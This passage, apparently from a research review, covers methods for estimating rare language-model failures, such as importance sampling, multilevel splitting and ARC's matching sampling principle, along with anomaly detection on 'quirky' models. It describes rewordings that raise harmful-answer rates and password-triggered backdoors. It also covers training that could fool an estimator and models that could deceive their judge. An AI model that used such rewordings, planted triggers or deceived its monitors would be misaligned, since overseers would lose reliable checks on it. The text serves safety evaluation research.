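| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Their proposal is a copy of the model under test, steered by altering its activations as it writes so that it refuses less often. An answer's weight is the product, over all its tokens, of the original model's probability divided by the steered model's, so small differences build up quickly. If the steered model makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than the original does, the answer's weight is about 1 in 17,000.

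The researchers keep the weights from becoming too uneven by blending the original model's probabilities into the steered model's. They can also switch to the original model partway through an answer. The two probabilities are then identical, so the remaining tokens don't affect the weight. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often but also makes the weights more uneven, so they use a tenth of the requests to find the best settings.

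With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, so it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for two faults that appear without any harmful request: inventing facts and agreeing too readily with the user. On 20 leading questions for each fault, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the fault was rarest.

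The comparison is weak evidence about the rarest answers. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 direct samples won't include one. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which direct sampling found nothing. Some of their estimates are far lower than 1 in 10,000. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion. No practical amount of direct sampling could check that estimate. It could be much too low if the steered model produced only harmful answers that Phi-4 would hardly ever give.

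### How much does the wording matter?

The low estimates make it harder to judge the effect of rewording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of each request. For the request about gender, the riskiest version raised Phi-4's estimated probability to 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times the estimate for the original wording. Some of that increase may be because the original estimate was too low.

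A direct test confirms that wording matters a lot. For each of 100 requests, the researchers drew 100 ordinary answers to the original wording and 100 to the wording they had estimated to be riskiest using importance sampling. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Importance sampling had correctly identified more dangerous wordings, even if some of its probabilities were wrong.

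Some rewordings also softened the request. For example, a question about how to "beat him up without getting caught", referring to a neighbour, became one about how to "physically confront" the neighbour and avoid detection. A model may answer the new version more readily because it sounds less violent, not just because the wording changed.

The researchers also used the estimates to predict the risk from new prompts. If a share F of the tested prompts have a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

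1 − Fⁿ.

The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers describe randomly splitting the rewordings into prompts for testing and prompts for checking the prediction. With 25 versions of each request, almost every request would have had versions in both parts, so the prompts used for checking were mostly rewordings of requests already tested. The formula also misses any risk when no tested prompt exceeds τ, because F is then 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any number of new prompts.

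### When the judge is wrong

All these estimates depend on the judge, a small language model trained for the StrongREJECT benchmark to grade answers to the same 313 requests. It scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Angell and colleagues count 0.75 or more as harmful. They don't report the judge's error rate on the answers they collected. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers as harmful, it would flag 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model, nearly matching the 63.9% reported for Qwen.

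The judge flagged only 17.9% of Olmo's requests, which limits how high its false-positive rate can be. If that rate were the same on every request, it could be at most about 1 in 50,000. At a higher rate, the judge would have flagged more of Olmo's requests. The limit doesn't hold if the judge makes more mistakes on certain requests or on certain models' answers. The 17.9% amounts to 56 requests, so one person could read a flagged answer to each in an afternoon.

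Importance sampling doesn't remove judge error, because it estimates the probability of whatever the judge flags. It can also make the error vary widely from run to run. Suppose the original model almost always refuses a request, while the steered model refuses 10% of the time in the same words. Each steered refusal then has a weight of about 10. If the judge mistakenly flags just one refusal in a run of 1,000 samples, the estimate is at least 1%, even if the true probability is one in a million.

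With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a mistake like this would happen in only about 1% of runs and leave no trace in the rest. A developer can guard against it by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights, because a few of them may determine the whole estimate.

### Searching through complete answers

Where a simple formula can define the event, researchers don't need a fallible judge. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied a model with 8 million parameters that had learned to write children's stories. They measured how often it produced text that was hard to read, using the automated readability index:

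4.71 × (characters/words) + 0.5 × (words/sentences) − 21.43.

A score of 1 corresponds to the reading level of a five- or six-year-old, and a score of 14 to that of a university student. Every story began with the same words about a rhinoceros in a forest, and the model continued each one for 100 tokens.

The researchers searched by taking a random walk through complete stories. At each step, they cut the story at a random point, had the model write a new ending and then either accepted or rejected the new version. Their rule made the walk visit each story x in proportion to

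p(x) × exp(−λφ(x)),

where φ(x) is the readability score. With λ at zero, the walk produces ordinary stories. As λ becomes more negative, the walk increasingly favours stories with high scores.

Dorman and colleagues strengthened this preference in ten stages, so each stage began with stories that already scored fairly high. They reweighted and combined the samples from all the stages using a method that chemists developed to study rare molecular states. Neighbouring stages contain similar stories, so the method can link the probabilities of ordinary stories to those of the strangest ones.

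Using about as much compute as 4.2 million direct samples, the walk reached scores whose estimated probabilities were orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could measure. The highest-scoring stories were full of repetition rather than sophisticated prose. In one, a character's name repeated "ru" more than 50 times, and a single very long word is enough to raise the readability score. The search was meant to count difficult stories, but it also found nonsense that satisfied the readability formula.

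The estimates for the rarest stories are uncertain. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the walks, some of these estimates changed by nearly their full value, although they think the estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude. They couldn't check them by direct sampling, because it produced too few of these stories or none. Yang and colleagues tried the method on other events with known probabilities, and it found no examples of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They argue that a walk that makes local changes to a text has trouble reaching failures that don't resemble anything nearby.

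Unlike steering, the method in its basic form needs access only to the model's answers, so outsiders could use it on a commercial model whose weights are secret. But it requires a score that changes gradually as an answer gets closer to failing. Dorman and colleagues note that if a score is zero for almost every answer, researchers will have to find a smoother substitute.

### Searching without examples of the failure

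Angell and colleagues needed some harmful answers to tune their proposal, and these would be hard to find for very rare failures. Yang and colleagues instead retrain a copy of the model to raise a related score that they can calculate for any answer. Suppose the failure is that an AI agent gives itself extra permissions and then deletes important data. The training could reward the copy for issuing a delete command, since the failure can't happen without one. Penalizing the copy for drifting too far from the original model helps keep the weights even.

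They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. For token events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. On the smaller model, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, averaged over events rarer than one in 10 million.

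The researchers made the comparison with other methods themselves, using much simpler events than a harmful conversation. The approach also depends on a good substitute score. If an agent can destroy data without a delete command, for example by overwriting it, training that rewards delete commands may steer the search away from those cases, and the penalty can't restore them to the search.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid having to build a separate proposal. They sample only from the original model and regularly shift their sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in failure. Someone still has to judge which unfinished answers those are.

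### When the search finds nothing

Every method in this section estimates a probability by adding up the weights of the failures it finds, so the estimate is exactly zero if it finds none. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated Wu and Hilton's tests and found that both search methods often returned zero for the rarest targets, even though every target had appeared in the original 4.3 billion samples.

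A search is most likely to miss a rare failure when its gradients don't indicate which tokens to try. Suppose a model produces a target only when three particular tokens appear in set positions, and having just one or two of them doesn't change the target's logit. If each token independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in its position, the failure has a probability of one in a billion. The search is then no better than guessing, and 65,536 attempts will almost certainly miss the failure.

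Finding no failures with importance sampling can be less informative than finding none with direct sampling. By the rule of three, n direct samples without a failure put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Samples from a proposal distribution give no such bound in general, because a failure that the proposal rarely produces could have a very large importance weight. A researcher can recover a bound by drawing some of the samples from the original distribution. If a tenth of the n samples come from the original distribution, the bound is about 30/n, which is no better than those samples would give alone.

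The same limitation applies to fixing the failures. Wu and Hilton suggest that developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of failing. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, it depends only on the failures that the search found, so training can lower it only by changing what the model does in those cases. Developers already do this in adversarial training, where they search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it to handle them correctly. Importance sampling only adds weights that show which failures matter most in normal use.

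*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) applies this approach to rare outputs. The method trains a proposal distribution to sample low-scoring answers, then trains the original model to produce them less often. In a small demonstration, this reduced bad answers with less loss of average performance than other training methods, and it could also make the model more resistant to attack.

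Training on known failures may also prevent others with the same cause, but Wu and Hilton warn that protection against one search method generally carries over poorly to another. If the search that supplied the training examples gives a low estimate after training, the failures may have become rarer, or the remaining ones may be those that this search can't find. For this reason, Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolating from a model's activations, which doesn't require an example of the failure, even though search gave better estimates in their benchmark.

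## Can the probability be estimated when no failure has been found?

Some probabilities are easy to estimate even when nobody can find an example of the event. The hash function SHA-256, for example, is a public procedure that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Finding an input that produces an output chosen in advance would take about 2²⁵⁶ random attempts, far more than any computer could make. But because the outputs look random, the probability that a random input produces the chosen one is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or 1 in 10⁷⁷. Wu and Hilton use this example to show a limit of importance sampling, which would estimate the probability as zero because none of the sampled inputs would match.

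The figure of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ is a reasonable guess, not a measurement. Suppose there are only 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, all equally likely. Almost certainly none of them gives the chosen output, in which case its true probability is zero. There is a minuscule chance that one does, making the true probability 1 in 2⁶⁴. The average, weighted by the chance of each case, is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. This estimate is far too low if someone picked the output by hashing one of the possible inputs.

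Wu and Hilton took a similar approach to estimating the probabilities of rare language model outputs. In activation extrapolation, they run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its logits or activations, and estimate the rare output's probability from the distribution's tail. They tested two versions on the same small Transformers they used to test their search methods. The rare event in these tests was the model picking a particular target token.

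### Extending the tail of a logit

The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference, uses the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. The model picks the target when this gap is zero. The researchers measure the gap's average and standard deviation over random inputs, assume it is normally distributed, and calculate the chance that it reaches zero.

Suppose the target's logit is on average 12 points below the highest logit, and this gap has a standard deviation of 2.4. The gap closes only if it shrinks by five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million inputs under a normal distribution. In a test of 65,536 inputs, the closest case would probably still be about 2 points short. The test measures the average and the standard deviation accurately, but it can't show whether the distribution stays normal over those last 2 points.

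The version that Wu and Hilton scored also has four adjustable constants, which they fitted to the true probabilities. Even with this help, it did barely better than giving every target the same probability.

### Turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion

The second version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, looks for rare combinations of fairly common parts. Just before their last step, these models represent the input as 512 activations, and each logit is a weighted sum of those numbers. The method works as follows:

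1. Run the model on n = 2¹⁶ random inputs and record the final activations.
2. Shift and rescale them so that they average zero, vary equally in every direction and have no correlations. Statisticians call this whitening.
3. Find the point closest to the average at which the model would pick the target token. The line from the average to this point gives the direction that matters most for this target.
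4. Split each recorded activation into a part along this direction, a, and everything else, b.
5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different inputs, and find the share of combinations that produce the target.

The estimate is therefore

(number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ produces the target) / n².

The 2¹⁶ inputs give 2³² combinations, or about 4.3 billion. For any given b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so a program can sort the a values once and look up how many fall inside the interval for each b, without testing every combination.

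Suppose the model picks the target only when both a and b are unusual in a particular way, and each is unusual in one input in 30,000. If the two are independent, both are unusual in one input in 900 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs will contain about two with an unusual a and two with an unusual b, but almost certainly none with both. Pairing every a in the sample with every b gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about five produce the target. That is close to the true rate of one in 900 million.

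The advantage depends on how evenly the two parts share responsibility for the output. For an idealised case in which a and b are independent and normally distributed, Wu and Hilton's formulas give these rough sample sizes for detecting an event with a probability of one in a billion:

| What produces the target | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| a and b contribute equally | 32,000 |
| b counts twice as much as a | 100,000 |
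| Only a matters | 1 billion |

In the last case, recombination doesn't help, because the billions of combinations still contain only 65,536 different values of a. An even split is hard to achieve because a covers one dimension and b covers the other 511, so the method searches for an especially important direction.

### When the parts are not independent

Whitening removes correlations between a and b but doesn't make them independent. For example, if a is distributed symmetrically around zero and b is a² minus the average of a², their correlation is zero even though a determines b completely. Recombining the parts would then create activations that the model never has.

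In the example with two unusual parts, the estimate is one in 900 million whether or not the parts are independent. The true probability is one in 30,000 if some feature of the text always makes both parts unusual, and zero if the features that make part a unusual rule out those that make part b unusual. Either connection would be too rare to affect the correlation much.

Wu and Hilton found that their method performed better with many more samples, but levelled off before matching their search methods. An uneven split should stop mattering once there are enough samples, so they attribute the levelling off to the independence assumption.

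### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

The ranking of these methods depends on how researchers score the estimates. Squared error, the usual choice, works badly for very small probabilities. If the true probability is one in a billion, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, while an estimate ten times too high has an error 81 times as large. Zero scores better than any estimate more than twice the true value. A method that always returned zero would therefore score very well, although its estimates would be useless to a developer.

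Researchers could instead use the squared error of the logarithms, which treats a tenfold error the same at every scale. But when the estimator is uncertain, this measure favors an answer that is too low. Suppose a failure's probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The average, about 1 in 200,000, predicts how many failures to expect. The squared error of the logarithms is lowest, on average, for an answer of 1 in 10 million, which is 50 times smaller.

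A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the honest average. Wu and Hilton's main score, Itakura–Saito loss, is a rule of this kind. These are its average values for each method, where lower is better:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
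| Search with independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Search and extrapolation both beat the constant guess, which stands in for direct sampling, and search did better than extrapolation. Quadratic Logit Decomposition came first in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input type (the one-layer model on Spanish text). Its practical advantage was that it could reuse 65,536 samples for every target, while the search methods had to start again for each one.

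All these scores include Wu and Hilton's correction based on the true probabilities, which a developer normally couldn't make. Without the correction, a single estimate of zero would make a method's average loss infinite.

### Reaching a failure in stages

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without this correction and added a new method, which adapts multilevel splitting to work on a model's activations. Multilevel splitting is a technique for simulating rare events in physics that divides one very unlikely event into a chain of fairly likely steps.

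The method scores each activation by how far the target's logit is above or below the highest of the others. The model picks the target if the score is at least zero. If L₁, L₂ and so on are rising levels that end at zero, the probability of reaching zero is

P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × …

The researchers estimate each factor in turn:

1. Start with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs.
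2. Set the next level so that about 40% of them score at or above it.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy through the space of possible activations in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
5. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived.

At 40% per stage, reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages. The random steps are necessary because copies of the same few survivors would soon provide no new information.

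The method needs a prior, meaning an assumed distribution for the activations, to determine which steps are plausible. Parulekar and Liu chose a Student-t distribution, which has a heavier tail than the normal. In the version they used, a value of 5 or more has a probability of about 1 in 490, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for a standard normal distribution. They chose this prior by testing on tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, a range that a developer could measure by direct sampling.

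The thickness of the tail made a large difference on the hardest type of input, random hexadecimal characters. For the 12 targets checked on the two-layer model, a normal prior gave 11 estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low, while the chosen Student-t prior gave only one. The thickness hardly mattered on the two other types of input tested.

The new method's prior still treats the whitened activations as independent. A prior that let all the activations be extreme together eliminated the one remaining bad estimate in that test. One case out of 12 is weak evidence, but it suggests that assuming independence can cause serious underestimates here too.

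Splitting and Quadratic Logit Decomposition can also assign a positive probability to a failure that never happens, because they consider activations that real text may not produce. Search avoids this problem because every failure it counts comes from an actual input.

### How the ranking reverses

To score estimates of zero without first correcting them, Parulekar and Liu use a loss that stays finite. For a true probability μ and an estimate m, it is the integral of

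(t − μ) / (t + ε)^α

from t = μ to t = m. They then divide it by μ^(2−α), so that an error of a given factor counts about equally for common and rare events. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when m is zero, and α sets the relative cost of underestimates and overestimates. If ε is zero, α = 0 gives half the squared error, α = 2 gives Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 treats errors in both directions equally:

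| Estimate | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

These are the average losses in their experiments, with ε slightly above zero:

| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
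| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 857 |
| Search with independent tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Search by random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

The search methods did best in 2024 but now do worst everywhere. Most of this change comes from removing the correction, since an estimate of zero is a severe underestimate. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its results. The 2024 scores show how informative a method's estimates are after calibration, while the 2026 scores show how far a developer could trust the raw estimates.

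The ranking of the two extrapolation methods also depends on how errors are penalized. Splitting does better when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, though the two are nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition does better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more between targets, and a few of its estimates are far too low. Hexadecimal characters account for over 90% of Splitting's average loss on the two-layer model with α = 2.

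A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release may prefer the method that overestimates, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed catastrophe. But overestimates could waste effort if the developer is choosing which of a thousand possible failures to investigate first.

Repeating the estimate would not reveal a bad one. Five runs of splitting on the same target usually gave very similar answers, but across targets the errors had a standard deviation of between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and type of input. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variation in the errors. Almost all the error comes from the method's assumptions, which are the same in every run.

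Some of the apparent error may come from the reference values. For a one-in-a-billion token, the reference probability is based on only about four appearances, so its typical error is 48%. At one in 100 million, the typical error is 15%. These errors are small compared with the methods' own, but they can affect a close ranking. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on every model, even with α = 1.5. Splitting's advantage was clearest for rare targets, including those that had appeared often enough to be measured fairly reliably. For the most common targets in the benchmark, it did worse on the two-layer and four-layer models.

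Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and three to seven times as long as the search methods. If given as much time as splitting, the search methods might have returned zero less often.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center wants to replace assumptions of independence with estimates based on a network's actual structure. It hopes to use these estimates on a model that behaves well in training but badly in use. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give a nonzero probability to anything the model might encounter. A developer would then estimate the probability of a catastrophe over that distribution. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough to exclude the many odd but harmless things a model will do when given so many strange inputs.

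The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how structure could help. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of meeting all three is then 1 in 10¹⁸. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples to find one such output, but three million samples, a million per condition, can give an estimate of the probability.

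Three million samples, one million per condition, would give a very rough estimate. A condition with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million samples, and the chance that all three conditions appear at least once is only 25%. With 100 million samples per condition, the estimate would typically be within about 17% of the truth and would still need only a tiny fraction of the samples that direct sampling requires.

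The estimate is only valid if the three conditions are independent, though. If they always occur together because of one cause, such as a certain kind of prompt, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

The research centre has turned this hope into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. If a network's output has variance V over random inputs, the average of N sampled outputs has an expected squared error of V/N. According to the principle, every type of network has a "mechanistic" estimator that is at least as accurate in about the same time, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation can be about as long as the network's list of weights and needn't be understandable to people. This is a much looser requirement than most interpretability researchers set themselves.

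An estimator is mechanistic if it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a function takes n bits as input and returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate the function's average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information and an initial guess of zero would estimate it as only 100/2ⁿ, because it counts only the tested inputs. It would estimate 1 only if given a reason why the function always returns 1. The research centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

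For a less extreme case, suppose a function of 100 bits returns 1 on 49% of inputs, and only the first 10 bits affect the result. Noticing that the average is below 50% would take about 10,000 samples. An estimator given the explanation that only those 10 bits matter can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. The explanation doesn't have to include the 49%. To keep explanations from simply including the answer, the principle requires the estimator to do well, on average, on randomly chosen questions about the network.

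An estimator that only matched the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare failures. If a failure has probability p, the variance V is about p, so N samples give an expected squared error of about p/N. An estimator that always answered zero would have a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N, so it would match sampling on every failure too rare for sampling to find. The research centre hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on all networks will do much better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit.

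### Success on networks with random weights

The clearest success so far is on the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a much simpler type of network that has no attention. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers in the previous layer and applies a simple function to each sum, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

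The average output of a single ReLU unit is easy to calculate. If the unit's weighted sum has a standard normal distribution, the average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. The calculation is harder in later layers, because the values there are no longer normally distributed and depend on one another.

The researchers keep track of this with cumulants, statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. In cumulant propagation, a program starts with the cumulants of the inputs and uses the network's weights to calculate those of each layer in turn. It ignores all cumulants above a chosen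 order K, apart from a few corrections. At the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimated average outputs, calculated without running any inputs through the network.

Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of fixed depth and large width n, their best method can match sampling's error using about 1/n of the computation. The proof covers polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU and applies only when the permitted error is small enough. In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256 with equal computation, the method's squared error was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers. With four, it was usually 10 to 100 times lower, and over 100 times lower in some cases. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when K was 4, though the theory predicts that it would again do better than sampling in a wider network.

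They also tested rare events by making the network output 1 when a certain sum exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method had a typical error below 30% for events with probabilities around 1 in 570,000. Direct sampling with the same computation would almost always miss these events. The method beat all the alternatives they tried until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

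This is strong evidence that a program can estimate the probability of an unseen event from a network's weights, but the networks were untrained. In a wide network with random weights, the high-order cumulants are usually too small to matter, so the program can ignore them. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so the cumulants the program ignores may be the largest ones. For this reason, the research centre does not expect the shortcut to work for every set of weights.

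Wu and colleagues used the method to train a small network to imitate a random one, by adjusting its weights to reduce the estimated error. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

### What trained networks would require

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, describes how the research programme could extend to a trained model. A program would monitor training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and pass this information to the estimator. The developer would then train the model further to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. The account does not respond point by point to the difficulties David Matolcsi discussed earlier in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, but it says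 that much of what is now central to the programme came later, and it acknowledges the remaining gaps.

The largest gap is in describing the structure of a trained network. The researchers' best guess is that a good explanation is a kind of compression. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle reproduce its millions of weights. But that program would take as long to run as the original training, so a practical explanation would also need longer descriptions that run faster. The researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of one, and they concede that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

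Structure can also be impossible to find in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its behaviour. As a simple example, suppose a model misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its prompt equals a stored value. An estimator given only the weights would put the probability at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. This is a good estimate if the stored value is random, but someone may have produced it by hashing a password, and could then trigger the failure at will.

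The weights would look the same in both cases, so the research centre wants to follow the training process, where the password might leave a trace. It conjectures that finding the explanation need not take more computation than training the model, so the total would roughly double. That would be a modest amount of extra computation for avoiding a catastrophe, but a developer could not use this method on a model that somebody else had trained without keeping the necessary records.

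Training a model to lower its estimated risk can exploit errors in the estimate. With Quadratic Logit Decomposition, for example, a model could lower the estimate without failing less often by making the two parts of its activations extreme on the same inputs. The estimator would therefore have to stay accurate even when training favors changes that make it underestimate the risk.

The estimator would also need a precise rule for what counts as a catastrophe. Wu and Hilton note that the rule can be another model's judgment, such as whether GPT-4 finds a bug in a piece of code. The estimator would then have to analyse both models together, and its estimate would include the judge's mistakes. *Competing with sampling* warns that a model more capable than its judge could learn to deceive it.

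Finally, the theory so far mostly uses inputs whose distribution has a known formula, such as the normal distribution, and nobody has a formula for the prompts that people send to a language model. The personal account accepts that researchers will have to learn about prompts by sampling them. It argues that this is safe because nothing has optimised users' habits to mislead the developer, whereas training may have optimised the model to look good. That argument doesn't cover attackers, who choose their prompts to cause failures, or prompts too rare to appear in the sample. The research centre has so far done little concrete work on real data.

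## Can a monitor flag a failure whose form nobody foresaw?

To estimate how often a failure happens, a developer first has to define exactly what counts as one. A monitor that checks a model's outputs during use also needs a definition if it looks for particular failures, such as toxic recipes or leaked passwords. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch failures that nobody has described in advance by flagging outputs produced by internal processing unlike that seen on trusted examples.

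Paul Christiano proposed the idea in ARC's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, using the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. It usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it would predict the same picture if a thief were about to swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras. The owner can't list every possible trick, but a model that accurately predicts a trick's result has to take the trick into account, so its internal computation should differ from its usual one.

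Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output on input x, such as how strongly the model predicts a diamond, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted examples. For a new input x*, ARC asks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted examples. If those mechanisms explain little of the difference, the output is an anomaly, whether or not the input looks strange. The model may process a question about an obscure village the same way as one about Paris, but process an ordinary question differently if it contains a secret trigger word.

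A monitor has a great advantage over a search for failures because it doesn't have to find the failing input. A search will almost certainly miss a secret 20-character trigger, but an attacker has to send the trigger to the model to use it. ARC expects recognising an input that contains the trigger to be far easier than working out whether a model has a hidden trigger at all. But the warning comes only when the failure is already under way. ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, but accepts that this may not be enough when the stakes are high.

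Christiano's proposal relies on a mechanistic explanation of the model's normal behaviour, and he thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations would be impossible. The detectors researchers have tested so far use statistics instead.

### Measuring distance from normal

A typical detector works as follows:

1. Collect trusted examples, on which the developer is confident that the model works normally.
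2. Run the model on them and record its activations, often at several layers.
3. Fit a statistical distribution to these activations.
4. Score each new case by how far it lies from that distribution.
5. Set a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of other trusted examples exceed, and flag everything above it.

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the list of activations for the new case and μ is the average over the trusted examples. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.

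For example, suppose a detector uses two features, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The distance of the point (x, y) from the centre is then

√((x² − 1.9xy + y²) / 0.0975).

The point (1.5, 1.5) is 1.5 units from the centre, and (1.5, −1.5) is 9.5 units away. Each coordinate is ordinary by itself, but the two features nearly always rise and fall together, so a high value of one with a low value of the other is very unusual. If the features are normally distributed, about 32% of trusted examples lie farther out than the first point, and fewer than one in a billion billion lie farther out than the second. A threshold of about 3 would flag 1% of trusted examples.

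A language model could produce this pattern if one feature tracked whether a statement was true and the other tracked whether the model was about to call it true. The two would normally match, and a detector could flag the cases where they didn't.

### Models with two ways of answering

To test a detector, researchers need a model with two known ways of producing the same kind of output. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was Bob. On addition, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as true. On questions about whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob's rule checks whether it is in the eastern hemisphere. The researchers trained eight language models on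 each of 12 tasks, making 96 quirky models.

The detector was fitted only to Alice's easy questions. At each layer, a probe, which is a simple classifier, was trained to predict the right answer from the activations. The detector combined the probe outputs from all the layers into one list and calculated that list's Mahalanobis distance from the lists for Alice's easy questions. The test was whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

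The detector's AUROC was about 0.95 with the best probes. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The result was promising, but every anomalous prompt contained the name Bob and no trusted prompt did, so the detector may have been detecting only the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for the faulty rule. The trusted examples used four of the "correct" names, and the test used 12 other names of each kind, with new and harder questions. On Mistral 7B, the extra names made Mahalanobis detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

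Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of features and scores. Besides the activations, they used estimates of how much each attention head affects the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. The table gives the average AUROC over the detectors they tried, for a selection of the tasks:

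| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
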